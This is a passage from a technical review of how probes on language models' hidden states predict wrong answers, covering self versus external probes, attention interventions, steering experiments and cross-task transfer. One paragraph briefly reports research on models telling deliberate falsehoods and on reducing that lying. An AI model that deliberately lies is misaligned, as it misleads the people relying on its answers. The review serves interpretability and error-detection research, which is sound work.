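In April 2026, Ashuach and colleagues published such a test. Their target models were the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model also served as a reader for the other two, and an embedding model with 8 billion parameters served only as a reader. The factual questions came from Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA and were asked without supporting documents. The mathematics problems came from MATH and GSM1K.

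Each target model answered every question once, always choosing the most probable token. The researchers labeled factual answers by string matching and mathematical ones with the datasets' official scripts. They then ran the question alone through each reader and took the last token's hidden state at every fifth layer. An L2-penalized logistic regression predicted the target model's error labels from that vector. Self-probes and external probes differed only in which model supplied the vector. The *premium gap* is the self-probe's AUROC, averaged over layers, minus that of the best external probe.

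On the full test sets, self-probes had no consistent advantage. External probes matched them for all three target models in mathematics, and for Llama and Qwen on factual questions. Gemma's self-probe was ahead by about 0.02 on factual questions. Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best external source for predicting the other models' errors, so they may simply be more informative about questions in general.

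External probes do so well partly because much of the signal comes from familiar names and concepts. The researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns, put these into the sentence "This text discusses …", and ran it through the target model. Probes on the resulting hidden states still predicted errors on the original questions. They kept 75 percent of the original AUROC's margin above 0.5 on TriviaQA and 54 percent on Mintaka. They did no better than guessing on GSM1K, a set of school arithmetic problems, because the names and nouns don't show how hard the calculation is.

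### Why agreement can hide an advantage

Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of the factual questions and 75 percent of the mathematical ones. This agreement makes it hard to interpret a tie between a self-probe and an external probe.

Suppose a reader model and a target model are either both right or both wrong on 800 of 1,000 questions, and only one of them is right on each of the other 200. An external probe that perfectly predicts which questions the reader model will get right, but has no information specific to the target model, predicts the target model's result correctly on 800 questions. A self-probe that is 80 percent accurate on both groups of questions also gets 800 right. The probes have the same overall accuracy, but on the 200 questions where the models' results differ, the self-probe gets 160 right and the external probe gets none.

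Ashuach and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on *disagreement subsets*, the questions that only one model in each pair answered correctly. They kept the probes they had trained on all the questions and restricted only the test set.

Retraining on the subset would have made the test invalid, because in that subset the target model is right exactly when the reader model is wrong. A probe on the reader's hidden states could score well by detecting the reader's own likely errors and reversing the prediction, without any information about the target model. This would work only because the researchers had used both models' graded answers to choose the questions, which are not selected that way when a detector is in use.

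### Where the models disagree

On the disagreement subsets, self-probes had a statistically significant advantage for all three models on all three factual datasets. A non-linear probe gave the same pattern. The table shows the premium gap in a larger version of the experiment that adds Qwen3 32B as both a target and a reader. Positive numbers mean the self-probe had the advantage.

| Target model | Mintaka, all | Mintaka, disagree | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disagree | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, disagree |
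|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.017 | +0.023 | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.002 | +0.032 | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.005 | +0.016 | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.014 | 0.000 | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 |

With the stronger reader included, the advantage remained significant in seven of the original nine combinations. Qwen3 32B's self-probe had a significant advantage on TriviaQA and HotpotQA but not on Mintaka.

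Ashuach and colleagues summarize the factual advantage as about 5 percent. This is a share of the distance that remains between the external probe and a perfect score:

(self − external) / (1 − external)

A 5 percent gain means 5 percent of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC of 1, not a rise of 0.05. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the gap of 0.034 is 6.8 percent of that distance, so the distance must be about 0.50. That puts the external probe at about 0.50 and the self-probe at about 0.53, compared with about 0.75 for the self-probe on the full test set. The self-probe is better on these questions, but only slightly better than guessing. The gaps are larger at the best layer, between 0.03 and 0.08 for the three smaller models.

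The size of the gap is also hard to interpret because the selection works against the external probe. Anything that probe has learned about its own reader model's success is misleading on questions where the two models differ. The researchers argue that harder questions alone can't explain the gap, since they would lower the performance of both kinds of probe equally, but this doesn't rule out an effect of the selection. The gap does suggest that hidden states contain something specific to each model, because neither probe would gain from the selection if hidden states reflected only general difficulty. It doesn't show how many more errors a self-probe would catch. The full test sets are a better guide to that, and the self-probe's advantage mostly disappears on them.

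This gap does not appear in mathematics. On the MATH disagreement subsets, self-probes scored 0.004 to 0.011 below the best external probe. On GSM1K, external probes were usually ahead, but the disagreement subsets there contain only about 140 to 220 questions for each pair of the smaller models.

Ashuach and colleagues suggest that a math problem's difficulty depends on its structure, which any model reading it can detect, while success on factual questions depends on what a particular model has memorized. The gap on factual questions fits this explanation because it is near zero in the early layers, appears between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the network, and then grows. Timing could also explain the mathematical result. The models could write up to 2,048 tokens of working, and an arithmetic slip halfway through may leave no trace in a hidden state computed before the first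 step. A self-probe that read the finished solution might still have an advantage.

### When the reader also sees the answer

All these probes use vectors from the question alone, so they predict whether the target model will answer correctly. A detector usually has the answer too, which can change the comparison in either direction. An external reader may recognize that the answer is wrong even if nothing in the question suggested an error. The target model's hidden states may show how close it came to giving a different answer.

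Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, compared models that saw the answer with models that saw only the question. They fine-tuned Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on about 10,000 graded responses to say "yes" or "no" to whether a response was correct, rather than using probes on frozen models. The score was the probability of "yes". In the question-only version, the model predicted whether a named target model would answer correctly. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The table gives AUROC.

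| Target model | Reader model | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Qwen2.5 72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |

Qwen and Llama predicted Llama's errors almost equally well from the question alone. When they also read Llama's answers, Qwen did better than Llama by 0.087. Qwen gets 83.5 percent of the exam questions right, against Llama's 78.3 percent, so it can more often recognize a wrong answer. Reading the answer also improved Qwen's predictions more for Llama's responses than for its own. This makes sense, because a misconception that leads a model to a wrong answer will probably also affect how it checks that answer.

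Fine-tuning might have overwritten a model's information about itself, so Xiao and colleagues also asked five models, without further training, to judge their own and each other's responses. Qwen3 8B was the best judge of all five models' responses. It scored 0.84 on Mistral 7B's, while Mistral scored 0.63 on its own. This is strong evidence that a more capable judge helps. It is only weak evidence about what a self-probe could add, because the test uses only the models' outputs, and Gekhman and colleagues found that a probe on hidden states ranks answers better than asking the model does. The comparisons also use full test sets, so agreement between models may hide an advantage that a model has in judging itself.

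The researchers then trained a single Qwen3 8B on graded responses from eight models. It predicted each model's errors better than a separate copy trained only on that model's responses, with an average gain of 0.041 in AUROC. Even for Qwen3 8B's own responses, AUROC rose from 0.835 to 0.867. Part of the gain may come from the larger amount of training data. In a version that received only the question and the chosen option, removing the target model's name lowered AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847, so most of what this version had learned applied to any model's answers.

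A partly written answer is an intermediate case. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies a model that passes text through the same layers several times. For answers that had not yet stated a result after 48 tokens, a probe on the hidden states predicted whether the eventual result would be right with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for a classifier based on the words in the prompt and those 48 tokens. These figures are imprecise because they rest on only 45 wrong answers. A fine-tuned language model predicted better than the classifier from the same text, and the paper concludes that across questions the hidden states "do not beat every reader of the visible text". The hidden states still helped distinguish between two answers to the same question.

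### A reader that wrote none of the text

Probes on an external model's hidden states can also detect errors in finished answers. Obeso and colleagues used probes trained on one model to flag invented entities in long answers by other models. AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of what the probes achieved on text written by their own model. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) also uses probes on other models' hidden states, to find where in an answer a hallucination begins and continues.

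*Grounding Probes*, from October 2026, tests an external reader on a larger set of human-labeled responses that models wrote from retrieved passages. The reader model receives the passages, question and response as plain text and generates nothing. The probe is a logistic regression on the reader's hidden states at a middle layer, averaged over the response and reduced to 512 dimensions.

The researchers trained the probe on 15,090 responses that human annotators had marked for unsupported claims, and tested it on 2,700 others. The responses came from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2, none of which served as a reader. With the six writers' responses pooled, AUROC rose only slightly with the reader's size, from 0.879 with Qwen2.5 3B to 0.884 with Qwen2.5 7B, 0.888 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.894 with Qwen2.5 14B.

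Some of the pooled score comes from differences between the writers. GPT-4 made unsupported claims in 9 percent of its responses and Mistral 7B in 56 percent, so a probe can score higher by recognizing the style of an error-prone model. Within a single writer's responses, the probe with the 14-billion-parameter reader averaged 0.857, ranging from 0.81 for GPT-4 to 0.92 for Llama 2 13B. Leaving one writer out of the training data barely changed the average, and the study estimates that it could lower the score by about 0.02. This is an encouraging sign that the probe would work on responses from new models, although all six writers date from 2023.

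The study also scored each response by the probability that the reader would answer "Yes" when asked directly whether any part of the response lacked support. AUROC was between 0.418 and 0.728, at least 0.166 below the probe on the same reader. The reader's hidden states evidently contained information that its answer to this question did not reflect. But the probe was trained on 15,090 labeled examples, while the readers got one untuned prompt and no examples. Llama's score of 0.418 is worse than guessing, which suggests that the prompt suited it poorly. A better prompt might narrow the gap considerably.

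These results concern whether a given passage supports an answer, not whether a model answers correctly from memory. If a passage wrongly names New Haven as the capital of Connecticut, the answer "New Haven" counts as supported and "Hartford" as an error. Everything needed to judge the answer is in the text, so the model that wrote it has no obvious advantage. But when a model answers from memory, an external reader may not know the fact. Probes trained on whether models answered questions correctly without a passage scored only 0.64 to 0.72 on the passage task, although they also differed in numerical precision and other settings.

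The passage task also shows why results from question-only vectors may not carry over to finished answers. In a comparison using 5,000 training responses, a probe on the reader's hidden states at the last token before the response scored about 0.52, close to guessing. Averaging the hidden states over the response raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.80.

*Grounding Probes* shows that an external probe can work well, but it doesn't include a self-probe, so it doesn't show how much accuracy an operator loses by using an external one. Researchers could make that comparison for the four of the six writers that have open weights.

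### What each choice of reader costs

The choice of reader also depends on what access the operator has and how often the target model changes.

| | Self-probe | External probe | Asking another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Target model's hidden states | Another model's hidden states | Another model's text output, ideally with probabilities |
| Extra computing | Almost none if states are saved during generation | One forward pass per answer | At least one forward pass per answer |
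| When the target model changes | Refit, usually with newly labeled answers | Keep the probe, but test it on new answers | Keep the prompt, but test it on new answers |
| Closed target model | Only for those with internal access | Yes | Yes |

A self-probe needs refitting for each new model because its weights apply to one model's hidden states. *CHORD* (2026) notes that a probe's input size ties it to the model it was trained on, and maps states of different sizes into a common padded space before testing a probe across models. Equal size isn't enough for a probe to transfer. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B have hidden states of the same length, but the models were trained separately, so the 500th number in one need not correspond to the 500th in the other.

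Fitting a probe takes little time. In *Grounding Probes*, it took 14 to 50 minutes per reader on an Nvidia A100, including the forward passes over all the training responses. Labeling the responses usually costs more. If the target model changes every few months, a self-probe may need thousands of newly graded answers each time, because the new model makes different errors. An external probe can stay in place as long as its reader, layer and numerical precision stay the same, but the operator should still check a sample of the new model's answers. Replacing the reader requires fitting a new probe, but the old labeled responses can be reused.

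An outside operator of a closed model must use a detector that works from text. There is less evidence for external probes on closed models. In the GPT-4 test set in *Grounding Probes*, only 42 of the 450 responses contain unsupported claims, and the probe scored lower on this set than on any other writer's responses. An operator who has the target model's weights can train both kinds of probe on the same labeled answers. If the self-probe does about as well, it has the advantage of needing less compute to run.

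## Experiments that alter the model's internals to find the signal's source

A probe can predict errors from information in the hidden state even if that information has no effect on the model's next token. A high AUROC therefore doesn't show whether the model uses the information to choose that token, or how the information got into the hidden state.

Researchers study both questions with interventions, in which they change one part of the forward pass, leave the rest alone and measure the effect. If they block information from the question and the probe's score for an answer changes, the score depended on the question. If they shift the hidden state along the probe's direction and the model's output changes, that direction can influence the output. Any change may disturb the model, so a good experiment also makes a similar random change as a control.

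### Cutting the link between question and answer

In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the signal in 12 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models. The models answered questions from PopQA, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions, and the researchers left out refusals. The main analysis used probes at the exact answer token, such as "Hartford".

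They also marked the key tokens in each question, which name the subject and the property asked about. In "What is the capital of Connecticut?", these are "Connecticut" and "capital". GPT-4o located the tokens, and a manual check found it right at least 96 percent of the time.

The researchers first measured how much the probe's result depended on attention between particular tokens, using

S(i, j) = |A(i, j) × ∂L/∂A(i, j)|

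where A(i, j) is the attention weight from token i to an earlier token j, and L is the probe's loss. S is large when the attention is strong and a small change in it would alter the loss. For attention to the key question tokens, the values formed two clusters, one near zero and one much higher. This suggested that some of the probe's predictions depend on the question and others don't.

To test this, they blocked attention from all later tokens to the key question tokens by setting those attention weights to zero in every layer up to the probe's. Information about Connecticut then couldn't reach the answer directly or through the tokens in between, so the model processed "Hartford" much as if the question were "What is the … of …?" They called the probe's prediction *question-anchored* if it changed and *answer-anchored* if it stayed the same.

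The probe's probability changed a lot for question-anchored predictions and hardly at all for answer-anchored ones. Part of this difference follows from the sorting rule, since the probe's verdict can't change unless its probability does. But blocking random question tokens had almost no effect, so the effect is specific to the key tokens.

In a second experiment, the researchers took correct answers and replaced the key tokens in the question with those from another question. "Hartford" is correct for Connecticut but wrong for Oregon, so a probe that detects whether the answer matches the question should change its prediction. Question-anchored predictions changed far more often than answer-anchored ones, and far more often than they did when the researchers replaced random tokens. The low rate of change for answer-anchored predictions is a weakness, because the probe's prediction usually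 doesn't change even though the answer has become wrong.

The final experiment removed the question and gave the model only the answer. Scores for question-anchored predictions changed substantially, while those for answer-anchored predictions stayed about the same.

Some answer-anchored predictions may still depend on what was asked, because an answer can repeat the question. In Luo and colleagues' example, the question is about the capital of South Carolina, and the answer also mentions the South Carolina State House. An answer such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" contains everything needed to check the fact, even when the question is blocked or removed.

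### Well-known facts, rare facts and the probe's input

Question-anchored predictions tended to concern well-known subjects, and the models answered those questions correctly more often. Answer-anchored predictions were more common for obscure subjects. Luo and colleagues conclude that the signal comes from information flowing from the question to the answer when a model has stored the fact, and from patterns in the answer itself when it hasn't.

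This is a good reason to run the question and answer through the reader model together. "Hartford" is neither right nor wrong on its own, so the reader model's hidden state might reflect whether it resembles a typical guess, but not whether it fits the question. A full-sentence answer loses less when the question is missing, but an operator can't count on every answer restating what was asked.

A probe on the unaltered hidden states could detect whether a prediction was question-anchored, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.93 across the four question sets and three of the models. Luo and colleagues describe this as the model's "self-awareness" of the two mechanisms. But like other probing results, this one doesn't show that the model uses the information.

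They used this classifier to build two detectors. One trains a separate probe on each kind of prediction and combines their outputs:

p(wrong) = π p_Q + (1 − π) p_A

Here p_Q comes from the probe for question-anchored cases, p_A comes from the probe for answer-anchored cases, and π is the estimated probability that the case is question-anchored. The other detector strengthens the answer's attention to the key question tokens when π is high and weakens it when π is low, then applies a probe to the resulting hidden state. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3 8B.

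| Method | PopQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit | 0.854 | 0.709 | 0.613 | 0.565 |
| One ordinary probe | 0.887 | 0.776 | 0.822 | 0.702 |
| Two ordinary probes combined | 0.891 | 0.787 | 0.846 | 0.712 |
| Two specialized probes | 0.921 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.746 |
| Adjusted attention | 0.940 | 0.831 | 0.878 | 0.791 |

The specialized probes gain 0.03 to 0.04 over one ordinary probe, and adjusting the attention gains 0.05 to 0.09. For Mistral 7B, the gains are 0.02 to 0.04 and 0.03 to 0.06, respectively. Combining two ordinary probes helps much less, so most of the improvement doesn't come merely from having a second probe. The attention method takes more work to run because it needs the positions of the key tokens and a second forward pass with the altered attention.

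### Errors built on real associations

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue, less encouragingly, in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge, and that recall can produce a wrong answer as easily as a right one. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. That association can help a model complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" correctly, but it can also lead it to give Chicago as his birthplace. When a model names a birthplace for someone it has no information about, it has no such association to draw on.

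To separate these cases, Cheang and colleagues turned facts from Wikidata, a public database, into 12,293 unfinished sentences. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B completed each one with their most probable tokens. For each wrong completion, the researchers blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the probabilities for the next token changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

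JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M), with M = (P + Q)/2

P and Q are the probabilities before and after blocking, and the sums run over the possible tokens. Suppose "Chicago" has a probability of 0.9 before blocking and all other tokens share 0.1. If blocking the name "Obama" lowers Chicago to 0.2, the divergence is 0.28. If it lowers Chicago only to 0.8, the divergence is 0.01.

An error counted as *associated* if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as *unassociated* otherwise. Llama got 3,506 completions right and 8,787 wrong. Associated errors made up 16 percent of Llama's errors and 14 percent of Mistral's.

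The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. Some correct answers must fall below the average for correct answers, so the associated errors depend on the subject more than those answers do. "Unassociated" errors can also depend on the subject to some extent.

The share of associated errors rises with the subject's popularity, which the researchers measured by Wikipedia page views. Among the least popular subjects, 5 percent of Llama's completions were correct, 1 percent were associated errors and 94 percent were unassociated errors. Among the most popular, the shares were 52, 14 and 34 percent. So associated errors made up about 29 percent of the errors on the most popular subjects, which users probably ask about more often.

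The researchers corrupted the hidden states at the subject's name and at the last token, layer by layer. The effects on the output were similar for associated errors and correct answers, and weaker for unassociated errors. These tests matter more than the attention results, which partly follow from how the researchers sorted the errors.

The vectors at the last token showed the same pattern. At layer 25 of Llama, the average cosine similarity between two vectors was about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, but 0.5 among unassociated errors. The vectors for unassociated errors contain little information about a particular person or place, so they stay close to what the sentence template alone produces and form a cluster that a linear probe can easily separate from the rest.

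Cheang and colleagues then trained detectors to separate correct answers from one kind of error at a time, with 1,000 examples of each class for training and 200 for testing. The table gives AUROC averaged over five random splits.

| Input to the detector | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
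| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The subject's popularity detects unassociated errors almost as well as a probe does, and using it requires no access to the model. For associated errors, popularity and answer probability are about as good as guessing, and the best probe is only moderately better.

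A high overall score can hide this weakness. If one probe did as well on both kinds of error as the separate last-token probes did for Llama, its AUROC on Llama's natural mix of errors would be

0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93 = 0.89

Someone who saw only the 0.89 might expect the probe to do well on errors like Obama's birthplace.

Cheang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama to refuse to answer where it would otherwise make an error. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82 percent of new errors of that kind. It also refused 28 percent of associated errors and 29.5 percent of questions it had originally answered correctly, so its refusals separated these two groups no better than chance. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for new associated errors to only 33 percent.

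### Does the probe mostly measure recall?

Luo and colleagues find that for well-known facts, the signal depends on the link between question and answer. Cheang and colleagues find that this link is just as strong for many wrong answers about well-known subjects. Despite seeming to conflict, both results would follow if a probe mostly measured how strongly the model had recalled the answer from the subject.

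Recalled answers are right more often than wrong, so such a probe would learn to treat a strongly recalled answer as probably right. Blocking "Connecticut" would remove the sign of recall and could change the probe's verdict on "Hartford" to "wrong". Replacing "Connecticut" with "Oregon" would do the same, because Hartford has no strong link to Oregon. For an obscure subject, there would be little recall to remove, so the verdict would often stay the same even without the question.

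A better test would change the question so that the answer becomes wrong but remains closely associated with the subject. For example, changing "largest city" to "capital" in a question about Illinois makes the answer "Chicago" wrong. If the probe's output also changed, recall of a link between Illinois and Chicago couldn't easily explain it. Few of Luo and colleagues' cases would test this, because they chose replacement questions at random and, for their main results, replaced only the subject.

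The signal probably includes more than recall. The last-token probes still scored 0.69 and 0.63 on associated errors, above chance (0.5). They read the last layer, although an earlier one usually works better, and apparently took the vector from the end of the prompt, before the model had processed the answer. A probe at the exact answer token might detect that "Chicago" doesn't fit "was born in", even though it fits "Obama".

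In the Volvo B58 example from Gekhman and colleagues, the model's top answer, "BMW", looks like an error of association, yet the probe ranked both correct answers above it. This is only one example, but it shows that a strong association does not always mislead a probe.

*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests one way associated errors might differ from correct answers. It divides the internals of two Gemma 2 models into functional groups. On TruthfulQA, wrong answers coincided with strong retrieval of associations, while truthful answers coincided with more activity in groups labeled as evaluative, including one called "Binary Fact-Check". If the labels are right, detectors might work better by using activity in the evaluative groups than by measuring recall.

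### Changing the hidden state along the probe's direction

A detector can be useful even if the model never uses the information the probe extracts. But anyone who wants to correct errors by editing hidden states, or to claim that the probe has found what the model believes, needs to know whether the model uses that information.

A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. Let u be a vector of length 1 in that direction. Researchers can *steer* the model by adding a multiple of u to a hidden state, or they can remove the direction:

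steering: h′ = h + αu

removal: h′ = h − (u · h)u

If h = (2, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), then u · h = 2. Steering with α = 3 gives (3.8, 3.4) and raises the value along u from 2 to 5. Removal gives (0.8, −0.6) and lowers the value from 2 to 0. The model then continues its forward pass from the altered state.

Neither steering nor removal is conclusive alone. Steering can push the hidden state to values that never occur in normal use, so an effect shows that the direction can influence the output, but not that it normally does. Removal tests this more directly, but if it has no effect, the model may be storing the same information in other directions or recomputing it in later layers.

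Several experiments have found clear effects from steering. Lee and colleagues took the difference between the average hidden states of wrong and right answers at layer 18 of Qwen2.5 7B as an error direction. On multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, strengthening this direction made the model less truthful, and removing it made the model more truthful. They compared these effects with those of ten random directions. The removal result is notable because it doesn't depend on an unnaturally large change to the hidden states. However, the experiment tested only choices among supplied answers, and in their pilot test the direction from supplied answers had failed to detect the model's own errors.

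Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, tested steering on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters as they judged whether a proposed answer to a question was correct. The steering direction was again a difference between average hidden states, this time taken just before the model replied and pointing toward correct answers.

Adding one unit of this direction at an intermediate layer raised the logit for "Yes" relative to "No" by 2.39 on average, which multiplies the odds of "Yes" by about 11. The shift was toward "Yes" in all 14 combinations of model and dataset. Random directions and directions fitted to shuffled labels had essentially no effect.

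The direction seems to influence the model's judgment itself, not just the probability of the word "Yes", though its effect depends on how the model has to express that judgment. When the options were A for correct and B for incorrect, the direction multiplied the odds of the reply meaning "correct" by about 3.7. With the letters reversed, it multiplied them by only 1.6.

The same work shows that a model can fail to use information that is available in its hidden state. When the question became "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", the models' replies separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.665. The original direction did no better, at 0.650. Jang and colleagues then removed the part of the direction that varied with the wording of the instruction, typically eight dimensions, and the direction's AUROC rose to 0.802.

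Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, also report that steering along probe directions reliably changes a model's behavior, which they treat as one of four criteria for saying that it has something like beliefs. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) found that steering could make a model more or less honest, and that setting 20 of the model's 1,024 attention heads to zero reduced lying. But the paper studies deliberate falsehoods on questions the model can answer, so its results may not apply to errors the model makes because it doesn't know the answer.

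### A persona from the year 1500

The main evidence against the idea that models use the information a truth probe extracts comes from a November forum post, *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026). Ghosh asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to take on the persona of a European scholar in 1500. The models then affirmed 41 to 89 percent of a set of falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3 to 6 percent without the persona. Truth probes' scores on these statements also moved toward "true".

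Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0 to 13 percent. For example, if a persona raised the share of falsehoods the model affirmed from 5 to 65 percent, a 13 percent reduction in that effect would leave the share at about 57 percent. If the persona changed the answers by changing what the model represents as true, removing the truth directions should have undone most of the effect.

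Ghosh also tried a probe at the position where the model generates its answer. The probe's scores correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but its direction accounted for only 1 to 18 percent of the persona's effect. A probe can therefore predict a model's output well even when its direction has little influence on that output.

These results are preliminary. They come from a short post by one person, who is fairly confident that the effect holds across models but less certain about the mechanism. They cover only linear probes, and the models may also carry the same information in ways that the removal didn't affect.

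The role-play setting may explain why the result differs from those of Jang and colleagues. A model needs some internal assessment of correctness to say whether an answer is correct, but a model playing a scholar from 1500 has to predict what such a person would say, which it could do from associations with the period without assessing whether the statement is true.

Neither setting quite matches the one in which an error detector operates. A closer test, which none of Lee, Jang or Ghosh ran, would train a probe on a model's own wrong answers, remove the probe's direction while the model answers new open-ended questions, and measure whether errors become more or less common.

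## Tests on new tasks, languages and kinds of answer

A probe that mostly measures how strongly a model recalls an answer may be of little use when the model has to calculate one. Researchers look for such limits with transfer tests, in which they train a probe on one set of questions and test it on another that differs in subject, task or language. The results matter to operators because users ask questions unlike those in any training set.

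### How a transfer test works

Suppose researchers train a probe on trivia questions and want to know how well it works on school mathematics. They should use only the trivia data to fit the weights and choose the layer, token and penalty, then score the probe once on the mathematics answers.

Choosing the layer by its score on the mathematics answers would overstate how well the probe works on a new task. Suppose the probe at layer 20 has an AUROC of 0.85 on trivia and 0.60 on mathematics, while the probe at layer 14 has 0.83 and 0.75. An operator with no graded mathematics answers would choose layer 20 for its trivia score and get 0.60 on mathematics. A researcher who reports 0.75 has chosen layer 14 using labels that this operator doesn't have.

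Studies also differ in what they count as success. On the instruction-tuned Mistral's trivia answers, for example, a probe that Orgad and colleagues trained on trivia scored 0.85, and the lowest logit scored 0.75. If a probe trained on another task also scored 0.75 on these answers, it would do well above guessing but no better than the lowest logit.

### Transfer between unlike tasks

In 2024, Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of their ten datasets and tested them on the others. They chose the layer and token using the test dataset. They also counted a reversed ranking as a success, so an AUROC of 0.30 became 0.70. Both choices favor the probes, because an operator could make them only with labeled answers from the new task.

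Most of the scores were above 0.5, but this means little because no score could fall below 0.5. On a new dataset, the probes rarely had a higher AUROC than the lowest logit did. The exceptions were datasets that require similar skills. Probes transferred among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and questions about film roles, which all depend on recalling facts, and among three tests of common-sense reasoning.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found a similar pattern without tuning the layer. They tested three small models, including Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on seven question sets, and another language model graded the answers. Probes transferred among TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA. Probes trained on biology questions or mathematics problems mostly worked only on their own subject.

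The researchers then compared the probes' weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal). Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5. The paper calls this near-orthogonal, which is a loose use of the term, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions would rarely have a cosine above 0.05, so probes with a cosine of 0.3 would be far more similar than expected by chance.

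Azizian and colleagues also trained probes with a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero. For most pairs of tasks, fewer than 15 percent of the nonzero weights were at the same positions, compared with over 30 percent for the pair TriviaQA and Natural Questions. This low overlap is weaker evidence of separate signals than it looks, because two probes can use the same signal from different positions. When several numbers in a hidden state carry the same information, such a penalty tends to keep one of them almost arbitrarily.

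Training on more tasks did not solve the problem, because probes trained on six of the sets still did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that set. A more complex classifier that chose among 16 small neural networks did no better than a linear probe. Even when the researchers used labeled answers from the seventh task to find the best weighted sum of the other six probes, the combination did worse than that task's own probe. Each task therefore seems to have some signal of its own.

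### From simple statements to a model's own answers

Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was trained on simple statements supplied to the model, so applying it to a model's own answers also tests whether it transfers. Servedio and colleagues ran this test on sentences that Llama 2 7B and OPT 6.7B generated in reply to trivia questions. For example, Llama wrote that Guinevere was married to Arthur on some runs and to Lancelot on others. The classifier transferred poorly, and adjusting the threshold gave no solid improvement. But classifiers trained on the generated sentences were also only 55 to 60 percent accurate on average, so the change of data can't fully explain the poor results.

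Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, got better results from similar training data. They first trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated versions of the same statements, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. Probes failed on all six topics with Llama 2 7B, succeeded on four with Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, and succeeded on all six with the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. They conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

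Negation is a useful test because "Hartford is not the capital of Connecticut" is false but contains two names that belong together. A probe that measures only the association between the names would tend to call this sentence true, although it would tend to correctly call an affirmative sentence with the wrong city false. It would therefore rank false negated statements above true ones. The positive results are less impressive because the standard for success was low and the researchers had chosen the layer using labeled statements that included negated ones.

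Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements and applied them to Llama 3.1 8B's answers to MMLU and TriviaQA questions. The probes worked on both, and on MMLU they generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU. Including wrong worked examples in the MMLU prompt made almost no difference, which suggests that the probes' scores depended on the final answer and not the whole text.

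The model generated 20 answers to each TriviaQA question, and 55.3 percent of them were correct. A probe trained only on statements, never on questions, accepted 80.3 percent of the answers, and accuracy rose to 64.1 percent among those. The probe therefore rejected about 35 percent of the wrong answers and 7 percent of the right ones.

The difference from the 2025 replication probably has several causes. Servedio and colleagues used only questions that the model got right about half the time. Bao and colleagues did not apply this limit, so their probe could benefit from recognizing hard questions. They also used a newer model and prompts that contained 20 worked examples. The older classifier did poorly on Llama 2 7B, the same model on which probes failed every negation test.

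### Transfer between question sets in DRIFT

In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) report some of the best transfer on a model's own answers. They tested the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, Natural Questions, WebQuestions (short questions about people, places and other entities) and MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice exam. Their detector is a small transformer that processes the hidden states of all the tokens. It has 4 to 30 million parameters, many more than a linear probe.

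The researchers used layer 19 for every transfer test, because tuning the layer on the test set would have fitted the method to data that was meant to be new. The choice may still partly depend on the test data, since performance peaked around layer 20 when they compared layers on WebQuestions. The table gives AUROC.

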